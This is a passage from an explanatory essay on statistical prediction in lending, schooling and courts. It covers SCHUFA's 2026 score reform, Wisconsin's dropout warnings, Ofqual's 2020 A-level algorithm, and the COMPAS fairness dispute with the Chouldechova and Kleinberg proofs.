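A score can be wrong about someone because her file contains very little. Suppose half the members of a group have a 2% risk of default, half have a 14% risk, and the lender's cut-off is 5%. If the lender can tell the two halves apart from their files, it approves only the safer half. If the files contain too little for that, everyone appears to have the average risk of 8%, and the lender refuses them all. If the average were below the cut-off, the lender would approve them all, including the riskier half.

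Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, was less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. (By R², the gaps were 18% and 16%.)

One possible cause of the gap is that American law forbids credit scores from using race, so the same formula is applied to groups whose defaults may follow different patterns. Another is that most of a model's training data comes from the majority. To test both, the researchers built their own models from 219 facts about some 365,000 applicants. They fitted separate models for each group, and then tried giving the smaller groups more weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning. Differences in credit files, such as having few loans, a short history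 or past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

A more sophisticated model won't help a lender much if the file lacks the facts that distinguish a safe borrower from a risky one. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the gaps in approval rates by up to about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it had been inefficient to refuse. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the simulation left out changes in loan prices and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. The lack of information also perpetuates itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build up a record of repaying one.

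### Who gains from a better model

More accurate predictions can still leave some groups worse off. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from machine learning.

Fuster and colleagues describe one way that a more flexible model can change predicted risk differently for different ethnic groups, even without information about race. For example, three equally large sets of borrowers, with low, medium and high values of some financial measure, might have true default risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. A model that can only fit a straight line will predict 1%, 5% and 9%. A more flexible model predicts all three risks correctly, so the predicted risk falls for the middle set and rises for the other two.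 If one ethnic group is entirely in the middle set and another is split evenly between the other two, the straight-line model gives both groups an average risk of 5%, while the flexible model gives the first group 3% and the second 6%.

A flexible model can also work out from other facts which group a borrower probably belongs to, but the researchers attribute most of the change to the first kind of flexibility. In their model of the market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. However, their summary for VoxEU, an economics site, reports that it helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. (Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version of the study as a warning that approvals could fall.) More people in these groups might therefore get loans, while those who would have been approved anyway might pay higher interest. A regulator who checked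 only approval rates would miss the increase in interest.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's reform, by contrast, simplified its model. The old scores used about 250 data attributes, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, although SCHUFA told the newspaper Hallo Wochenende that they used 100 criteria. Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice had put the company under pressure to explain its scores. Consumers can now see their data for free and, according to SCHUFA, calculate the score themselves without statistical expertise.

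heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, written while SCHUFA was still developing the score, explains how the company planned to simplify it. It would keep logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each fact about a person:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is a recorded fact and each *b* is its weight. A bureau can rescale each fact's contribution into points, but the sum is easy to follow only if the effect of one fact doesn't depend on another. In SCHUFA's old scores, the effect of one fact often depended on others. Applying for a credit card affected six interacting factors, and SCHUFA could tell people only that the result depended on the individual case. The new design removed interactions as far as possible and favoured facts for which a higher value always means a higher risk.

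SCHUFA also changed how it treats shopping around, and now counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. It says enquiries make up about 20% of the new score, compared with 40% of the old bank score. The published points are consistent with the 20% figure, since the two enquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points.

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that its simpler score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. But he also warns lenders that going from about 250 attributes to twelve may reduce predictive power, and advises them to check whether they need other data. Before the launch, a SCHUFA manager told heise online that newer market data would have improved the score significantly, but that dropping facts that were hard to explain cancelled the gain. If he was right, the new score is no less accurate than the old one, but less accurate than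 it could have been. SCHUFA's assurances don't include before-and-after accuracy figures, so the size of this loss is unknown.

SCHUFA says that 83% of people stay in the same class, 9% move up and 8% move down. If that applies to everyone in its files, more than five million people move down. These figures show how often the two models put people in different classes. Data on later defaults would be needed to tell which model was more accurate.

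Outsiders can use the published points to question the criteria. A man who has just settled an old default gets 100 points instead of 264 for payment problems. If he has the maximum on everything else, he still scores 835, which is rated "excellent", while the woman who has never missed a payment starts from 681. This could be statistically sound, since people with long histories may be safer even after a default, but SCHUFA would have to publish default rates to prove it.

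*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on complaints collected between March and May 2026. People objected to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper provider or being young. One complainant asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. The federation chose striking cases and says that they can't be used to judge how common such problems are. They do show that people who can see the formula may still not accept it.

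Many applicants also can't recalculate the score that their lender uses. SCHUFA says that about 25% of the companies that used its old industry scores have switched to the new score, and it expects about half of its customers to have done so by the end of 2026. The old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that in September 2026, journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also offers other models, including a separate mortgage score. SCHUFA rejects the charge of secrecy, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Still, the extra models weaken its claim that individuals and companies now see the same score, and they make it harder to infer from lenders' satisfaction that twelve criteria are enough.

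### Would a loan officer do better?

Unlike a scoring model, loan officers can question applicants, but their discretion has a poor record. Will Dobbie and colleagues studied a British high-cost lender whose staff decided on applications. They found bias against immigrants and older people when they measured it by the loans' long-run profit, but none when they measured it by short-run default, which the firm used to evaluate its staff. The staff had apparently learned to meet the target their employer set. Replacing them with a model trained on the same target might not have helped, but a model that predicted long-run profit would have removed the bias and increased the lender's profit.

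Online lending is a partial test of what happens when lenders and borrowers don't meet face to face. Robert Bartlett and colleagues examined American mortgages for which the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the risk of default. These companies charge lenders a fee from a table based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers in the same cell of the table pay different interest rates, the lender can't justify the difference by the risk of default.

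A 2019 working paper found that Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher on loans to buy a home, or about 158 dollars a year on a loan of 200,000 dollars. Online lenders' algorithms also discriminated, but about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. In the version published in 2022, however, online lenders' gaps on these mortgages were similar to other lenders', and were smaller only on some government-insured loans. One explanation is that both kinds of lender charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. An algorithm that sets prices for profit can do this even if nobody at the firm is prejudiced.

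Language models could reintroduce something like an officer's discretion, because they process a whole application and produce a recommendation. In a study first circulated in 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave such models real mortgage applications with the applicant's race and credit score varied. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals. The models are now old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. The experiment also tested for equal treatment without measuring how well the models predict default. But it does show that software has an advantage, because a lender can run the same application through it twice, changing only the applicant's race.

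The case for automatic approval is fairly strong. The applicant gets the loan she asked for within minutes, and no loan officer can turn her down because of her accent. The main danger is that she can't afford the loan, which the lender can address by checking her income. The case for automatic refusal is weaker, because refused applicants who would have repaid have no way to prove it. In the earlier example, 160 of the 200 applicants whom the bank's rule would have refused went on to repay.

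A reviewer won't find them by rereading the same file, for the reasons given in the last section. He needs new facts, such as savings, a new job or the reason for an old default. New facts are most likely to change the decision in borderline cases, where a small shift in the estimated risk is enough, and in thin files, where the score was based on little data. The man with 300,000 euros is an easy case for a bank that asks to see his account, but SCHUFA can't consider money it has no record of. Some of this evidence could also go straight into a model, so thin files are a reason to collect more facts, whether a person or a model then makes the decision.

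Whether a bank will pay for such reviews depends on the size of the loan. Suppose that documents allow a reviewer to pick out 50 of the 200 refused applicants whose risk is really 2%. Each of those loans earns the bank 180 on average, or 9,000 in total, so the reviews are profitable only if they cost less than 45 per file. For loans ten times as large, the limit is 450. If the bank decides by profit alone, small borrowers are therefore the least likely to get a review. If one also counts the harm of 1,600 to each wrongly refused applicant, reviewing even the small loans is worth up to 437 per file, but almost all of that benefit goes to the applicants, so the bank has little reason to spend the money.

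## Education: predicting dropout, admission and grades

Schools and universities use predictions for three different purposes: to offer pupils help, to choose between applicants and, in one notorious case, to award grades. The harm from a mistake depends heavily on the purpose. Suppose that a system misjudges how well a pupil would do:

| Use | It expects too little of her | It expects too much of her |
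|---|---|---|
| Offering help | She gets support she didn't need, and perhaps a discouraging label | She misses support she needed |
| Selecting applicants | She loses the place, and nobody finds out how well she would have done | She may struggle, and another applicant loses the place |
| Awarding a grade | Universities and employers see a lower grade than she deserved | She has a grade she didn't earn, which makes other people's worth slightly less |

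Prediction seems easiest to defend when a school uses it only to offer help, because underestimating a pupil then does the least harm. But a warning about a pupil is useful only if the school can act on it. The EU's AI Act classes systems for admissions and for assessing learning as high-risk.

### Wisconsin's warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ranked pupils fairly well. Perdomo and colleagues compared its predictions for about 215,000 pupils in the last year of middle school with their later outcomes, and found an AUC of 0.80, higher than those of the criminal risk tools described earlier. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. Because most "high risk" pupils graduated on time, the label would be far too inaccurate to justify expelling pupils, but its errors are tolerable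 if it is used to send them to a counsellor.

The scores were less reliable as probabilities, because they were too low for everyone, especially white pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating on time, white pupils scored around 35% and the others closer to 60%. A school that worked down the list would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (The Markup, 2023), written by two pupils, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the system called black and Hispanic pupils "high risk" far more often and that the label discouraged them. Both complaints can be right, because a group with a lower graduation rate can get more labels overall while its pupils still rank below equally at-risk pupils from other groups. Which problem matters more depends on whether the label brings help or only stigma.

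To test whether the label helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Wisconsin added a margin of error, usually about 3 percentage points, to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating. Pupils whose total was below 78.5% were labelled "high risk", and those slightly above were labelled "moderate risk". Pupils at 78.4% and 78.6% are practically the same, so if those just below the cut-off graduate more often, the label is the likely reason.

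Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. This would be a large effect, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The interval also makes large net harm from stigma unlikely near the cut-off. The method can't show how the label affected pupils with far lower scores, who probably needed help most.

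Trials elsewhere have also had mixed results. In one, researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence and, according to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), fewer pupils failing courses. But Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grade averages. The best result comes from Georgia State University, where advising based on student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Students got the advising along with the predictions, so the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed.

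Wisconsin didn't prescribe how schools should act on a score, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Even if the label worked, the state couldn't have learned which kind of help was responsible. In October 2023, the state told districts that it was pausing the system while it explored other tools.

### Would knowing the school be enough?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They fitted two models by the same method, one using everything known about each pupil and the other using only facts about the school and district, such as spending, average test scores and local income. They took the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, the same share that Wisconsin labelled high risk. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level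 model.

The researchers argue that this gap doesn't matter. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates. The school-level model is also cheaper, and it points to remedies such as smaller classes, which can't be given to one pupil alone. Five of the state's more than 500 schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

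The argument depends on help raising every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same amount. Suppose instead that help works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time. The 1,000 pupils selected by the full model include 390 of these, so help would produce about 49 more on-time graduates. The 1,000 selected by the school-level model include 320, so help would produce 40 more. Individual predictions would then have a modest benefit. They would also identify struggling pupils in good schools, whom the school-level model misses. The researchers reply that good schools are more likely to have staff with time for these pupils. They also warn against applying their result to places such as New York City, whose social and geographic make-up may be very different from Wisconsin's.

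### Risk and benefit

A school with a limited number of tutoring places wants to know how much difference a place would make to each pupil. That is

chance of graduating with help − chance of graduating without it,

and a dropout score estimates, at best, only the second term. Suppose one boy has a 30% chance of graduating because he works nights to support his family, and tutoring would raise it to 32%. A girl who is merely behind in mathematics has a 60% chance, which tutoring would raise to 80%. An accurate system puts the boy first. Thirty places for pupils like him would produce 0.6 more graduates on average, while thirty for pupils like her would produce six. The boy still needs help, but tutoring is the wrong kind.

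Schools may still have good reason to help the pupils at highest risk. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss Swiss data on job training. The people most likely to stay unemployed gained the most from the best courses, but had been less likely to get onto them. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to a person under each available option, which requires data on similar people who did and didn't get the help. A school with more eligible pupils than places could collect such data by drawing lots for some of the places.

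Acting on a prediction can also change whether it comes true. If an employment office denies training to people with poor prospects, they stay unemployed and the prediction looks accurate. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, and it is hard to detect because the records seem to confirm it. A dropout warning should be self-defeating: the school helps the pupil, she graduates, and the system appears to have been wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a warning system is doing any good. (Wisconsin's excessive pessimism is not evidence of success, though. Its scores for some white pupils were about 45 points too low, far more than any plausible effect of the help.)

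Zezulka and Genin also describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma at low risk of death. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which was why they survived. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that made their scores low.

### Nevada's funding formula

Nevada may have made a similar mistake with school funding. It used to count pupils as "at risk" if they qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, a rough measure of poverty. For the 2023–24 school year it switched to the GRAD score, which the software company Infinite Campus calculates from roughly 75 facts about a pupil's academic record, attendance, behaviour and circumstances. By law, only the lowest-scoring fifth count as at risk, however many pupils are struggling.

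According to the Nevada Department of Education, the number of at-risk pupils fell from 271,618 to 97,395. Schools received at-risk money for only 63,049 of these, because the others already attracted funding for special education or learning English. Total at-risk funding still rose from 67 million dollars to about 198 million, and the amount per funded pupil rose from 243 dollars to 3,137 (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *At-Risk Definition History*, 2024). Many schools gained, but Mater Academy of Nevada, a charter school, went from 1,951 at-risk pupils to 45 funded ones, and its at-risk money fell from about 470,000 dollars to 141,000.

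The Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the commission's chair, Guy Hobbs, defended the narrower definition to lawmakers by arguing that spreading money over more pupils dilutes it. He is right that each pupil would get less, but a poor pupil may be on course to graduate because her school has been spending extra money on her, much as extra care helped the patients with asthma. The score then counts her as safe, and the money goes elsewhere.

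Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, found that 16,984 pupils, 27% of those funded, lost their at-risk status within a year because their scores changed, while 19,055 others gained it. If Nevada had instead counted pupils whose families receive certain kinds of public assistance, only 12% would have lost their status through changes in eligibility. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group, objects in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that pupils can lose the support that helped them succeed. The figures are consistent with this, but pupils can also cross the cutoff because others did worse or because the score is noisy. The evaluation assumes that the score predicts graduation accurately and doesn't test this. The commission voted in March 2024 to drop the fixed one-fifth cutoff, but it was still in state law in May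 2026.

### Choosing applicants

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a system called GRADE (unrelated to Nevada's score) to help select PhD students. Its designers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, described it in a paper. It used logistic regression, trained on the admissions committee's past decisions, to predict whether the committee would accept an applicant based on their grades, test scores, previous universities and recommendation letters. GRADE didn't predict who would make a good researcher, and if the committee had been undervaluing some kinds of applicants, the system would learn to undervalue them too.

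The choice of target is understandable, since universities, like lenders, never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. But it means that GRADE's accuracy measured only its agreement with the committee. GRADE gave each applicant a score like a human reviewer's and explained what had influenced it most. Staff checked the clearest cases quickly and spent most of their time on borderline ones. The designers estimated that this cut reviewing time by at least 74%. The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, saying it had become too difficult to maintain, although critics had also objected that it could entrench past bias.

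If the scores are roughly right, it makes sense for reviewers to spend time on borderline applicants. But an unusual applicant whose score is far too low will be near the bottom, where she gets only a quick check.

Virginia Tech introduced a more limited use for its 2025–26 admissions, in which software replaced one of the two people who scored each applicant's essays. If its score differs from the human reader's by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essays. This check misses mistakes that the software and the reader share. A 2026 field experiment in admissions examined another risk, that a reader who sees a score first may stop judging independently.

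### England's A-level grades in 2020

English pupils usually take A-level exams at eighteen, and most university offers depend on the grades. When the pandemic led the government to cancel the 2020 exams, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. For large classes it ignored the estimated grades and used a statistical method:

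1. Work out what share of the school's pupils got each grade in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors at GCSE, the exams taken at sixteen.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

A further step kept the national results in line with earlier years. The adjusted share for each grade was

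*C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*),

where *C* is the school's past share, *q* is the share that national data would predict from this year's pupils' GCSE results, *p* is the same prediction for the earlier pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with GCSE records.

A hypothetical physics class has 20 pupils, at a school where nobody has got an A*, the top grade, in three years and 5% got an A. The best pupil has excellent GCSE results, and her teacher expects an A*. Nationally, 30% of pupils with results like hers get one. Nobody else in her class or the earlier classes had a realistic chance of an A*, so her record raises the class's predicted share of A*s by 30% / 20, or 1.5 percentage points. That is 0.3 of a pupil, which isn't enough for one A*, so she gets the class's single A. The second-best pupil, whose teacher expected an A, gets a B. Neither pupil can change this, because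 their grades depend mainly on the results of pupils who took the exam before them.

The same girl would probably have got her A* at a school with a history of them. She would also have kept her teacher's grade in a very small class. Ofqual thought statistics unreliable for small numbers, so it used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and a mixture of teachers' grades and statistics for classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and teachers' estimates were generous. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

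Ofqual had reason to worry that teachers' grades were too generous. About 38% of the grades teachers proposed were A or A*, compared with 25% of those awarded in 2019, and accepting them would have favoured pupils with optimistic teachers. Ofqual's method controlled the national totals well, but Ofqual could test the method's accuracy for individual pupils only on past years. It had no teachers' rankings for those years, so it used the order of pupils' actual exam marks, which was presumably more accurate than the teachers' rankings the method relied on in practice.

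When pupils received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, mostly by one grade, and 2.2% were higher. Some pupils lost university places. Pupils could sit the exam in the autumn to show that a grade was wrong, but by then their university course might have started. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and let each pupil have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

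The main objection was that a grade is supposed to certify what a pupil has shown she can do, and the results of earlier pupils at her school are not evidence of that. Better data might have reduced the errors, but it wouldn't have answered this objection. A dropout warning is different because it is a prediction, which a school can revise when it learns more. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, teachers set the grades from pupils' own work, with no statistical model to adjust them, and about 44% of A-level grades were A or A*.

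## Courts: predicting reoffending in bail, sentencing and parole

A criminal sentence, like an exam grade, is partly a judgement on what someone has already done, and a prediction can't supply that part. But at a bail hearing, the law presumes the defendant innocent, so the judge isn't there to punish him. She mainly needs to know whether he will come back to court and whether he will harm anyone before trial. She still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing an unconvicted man, but an accurate prediction would tell her much of what she needs to know.

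After a conviction, the judge has more to consider than the risk of reoffending. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin listed the usual purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public. The risk that an offender will offend again bears directly on segregation and to some extent on rehabilitation. It has little to do with how much punishment he deserves, or with deterring other people. For example, few people would spare an eighty-year-old man prison for poisoning his wife for the insurance money, even if he were very unlikely to kill again.

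Parole is closer to bail than to sentencing. The court has already fixed the sentence, so a parole board can concentrate on whether the prisoner is safe to release. The board also knows how he has behaved in prison. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find no other criminal risk tool in real use that was based on advanced machine learning.

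### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor checklist mentioned earlier, is a tool for bail decisions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation built it from the records of 1.5 million cases in about 300 American jurisdictions, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), though a later study of the tool in New Mexico gives the number of cases as 750,000. The PSA separately scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence before the current case ends.

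Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points. These are the ones for a new arrest:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
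| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total, from 0 to 13, then becomes a score from 1 to 6. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for burglary. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour that didn't lead to jail, and he missed a hearing last year. He gets two points for his age and one each for the conviction and the missed hearing. His total of four gives him a score of 3. If he were 23, his total would be two and his score would be 2. His score for the risk of missing court is 4 out of 6, mostly because of the hearing he missed, and he gets no "violence flag".

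A defendant's lawyer can check the scores on paper. Courts must not calculate them by hand, because staff make mistakes, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the result for each factor in their reports. They must also keep the three scores separate, because a combined score could make a man who forgets hearings look the same as a man who attacks people, when the first needs a reminder and the second may need to be in jail.

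The judge sees the scores along with a recommendation from a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's example for Fresno County, California, a defendant who scores 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest is released on a promise to return to court. One who scores 5 and 6 is also released, but pretrial services supervises him. A top score needn't mean jail, and the judge can be stricter or more lenient than the recommendation.

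### COMPAS

COMPAS, the commercial tool that Dressel and Farid compared with untrained people, is much harder to check because its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), kept the calculations secret. Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that made COMPAS notorious, reports that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or staff answer from criminal records. The formula includes education and employment as well as past offences.

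In Wisconsin, judges see COMPAS scores in the presentence report, which corrections staff prepare after a conviction. A bar chart shows three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. A separate section covers needs such as housing and treatment for addiction. The corrections department warns that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about one case in ten.

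Nobody has shown that the secrecy protects anything very valuable. Dressel and Farid's two-fact formula predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In the Wisconsin case, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts also predicted it about as well: sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests.

### Youth and blame

Being 22 or younger adds as much to the PSA's new-arrest score as having been to prison. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published alongside the 2016 article, found that age was the strongest predictor of a high COMPAS score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score medium or high, after adjusting for criminal record and other differences. Age is a reasonable predictor, since young people do get arrested more.

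But youth is also a standard reason for blaming someone less. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18, partly because of adolescents' immaturity and susceptibility to pressure. A man of 21 is legally an adult, but if he is less mature than a man of 45, the same reasoning applies to him, though less strongly.

Suppose these two men burgle a house together and have identical records. The younger man gets the higher risk score. His youth is a reason to hold him longer if the aim is only to prevent crime, but a reason to give him the shorter sentence if the aim is only to punish him as he deserves. Most judges care about both aims, so they need to know that his age is the reason for his higher score. A PSA report would list his age as a factor, but a bar chart with an 8 on it leaves the judge to guess, and she may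 take the 8 as evidence of a bad character. She would then punish him more severely because of his youth, even though it makes him less to blame. Unemployment and poor schooling create the same problem, since hardship can make a crime both more likely and more forgivable.

### Arrests are not crimes

Both tools predict arrests, so they miss undetected crimes and count arrests of innocent people. The PSA's "new criminal arrest" doesn't require a conviction, and it includes cases where the police only issue a summons.

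These errors matter more when they affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 40% of the defendants released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. Police catch three-quarters of these people in one neighbourhood and half in the other, so the rearrest rates are 30% and 20%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier, even though people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate. Checking its predictions against later arrests won't expose the mistake, because those arrests reflect the same difference in policing.

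How much this happens is hard to measure. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who found that racial gaps in another tool's scores were more consistent in the United States than in Canada. They suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

A court could instead predict only arrests for serious violence, which is closer to what judges fear. But serious violence is much rarer, which has the consequences described earlier. In Broward County, only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime were charged with one within two years.

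### The dispute over Broward County

ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, used Florida's open-records law to get two years of COMPAS scores from the county sheriff. Its reporters matched the scores to later criminal records and counted a medium or high score (5 to 10) as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
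|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: medium or high scores among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low scores among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among people with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled a risk.

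Northpointe replied that the last row was the right test. A medium or high score meant nearly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data and found both claims approximately true.

ProPublica counted medium scores as predictions of crime, which some critics also thought set the cut-off too low. This choice made little difference to the dispute, because Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at a much higher cut-off too. She also cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as harmful as a false positive. The formula given earlier turns these ratios into cut-offs of about 28% and 6% risk, so anyone who accepts the estimates should want a low cut-off.

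ProPublica made a mistake with its data. It included some people who had been scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up, but only those who had been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also made a high score look more reliable than it was. But it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

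### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova showed that a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates if one group is rearrested more often than the other. Her proof rests on one equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flags. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom it does not flag. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group who have a new arrest.

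The equation follows from counting people. Take two groups of 1,000, and suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both. In the first group, the base rate is 50%:

1. Police rearrest 500 people, and the tool had flagged 60% of them, which is 300.
2. Since 60% of all flags are correct, these 300 correct flags come with 200 wrong ones.
3. The 200 wrong flags fall on the 500 people who were not rearrested, so the false positive rate is 40%.

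In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who are rearrested and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who are not, a false positive rate of about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

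The equation can also be used to estimate how much of the Broward County gap comes from the different base rates. If COMPAS's overall PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%) had applied to both groups, its false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

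The gap has consequences if courts punish people for their scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone above the cut-off a longer sentence. If the policy added a year, black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not be rearrested.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without any cut-off. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted the average score of people who don't reoffend to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people who do. Let *x* be the first average and *y* the second. With calibrated scores, a group's average score must equal its base rate *p*, so

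*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*.

Unless the predictions are perfect, this rearranges to

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must be too. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). For the conditions to hold even approximately, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

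The result applies to any risk estimates, whether they come from COMPAS or from a judge's own assessment, so it is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that some gap was unavoidable, given predictive parity and those base rates, but COMPAS could still be biased, because a tool can also have unfair inputs. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after it adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. One possible reason is that COMPAS uses facts about jobs and education, which the adjustment left out. Whether a court should use those facts is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

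The proofs also don't explain why the base rates differ. The gap between 51% and 39% could reflect differences in offending, poverty, policing or all of these. If police were more likely to catch black offenders, a tool with perfect predictive parity for arrests would overstate black defendants' risk of committing crimes.

People still have to choose between the kinds of fairness. Kleinberg and his colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants, but it would treat two people with the same predicted risk differently because of their race. If it keeps one cut-off, it will jail a larger share of harmless black defendants than of harmless white ones. I don't expect better statistics to make either option acceptable to everyone.

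As with dropout warnings, the choice is easier when a high score leads to help. Unequal error rates are a much smaller problem if a flagged defendant gets a text message about his hearing than if he goes to jail.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

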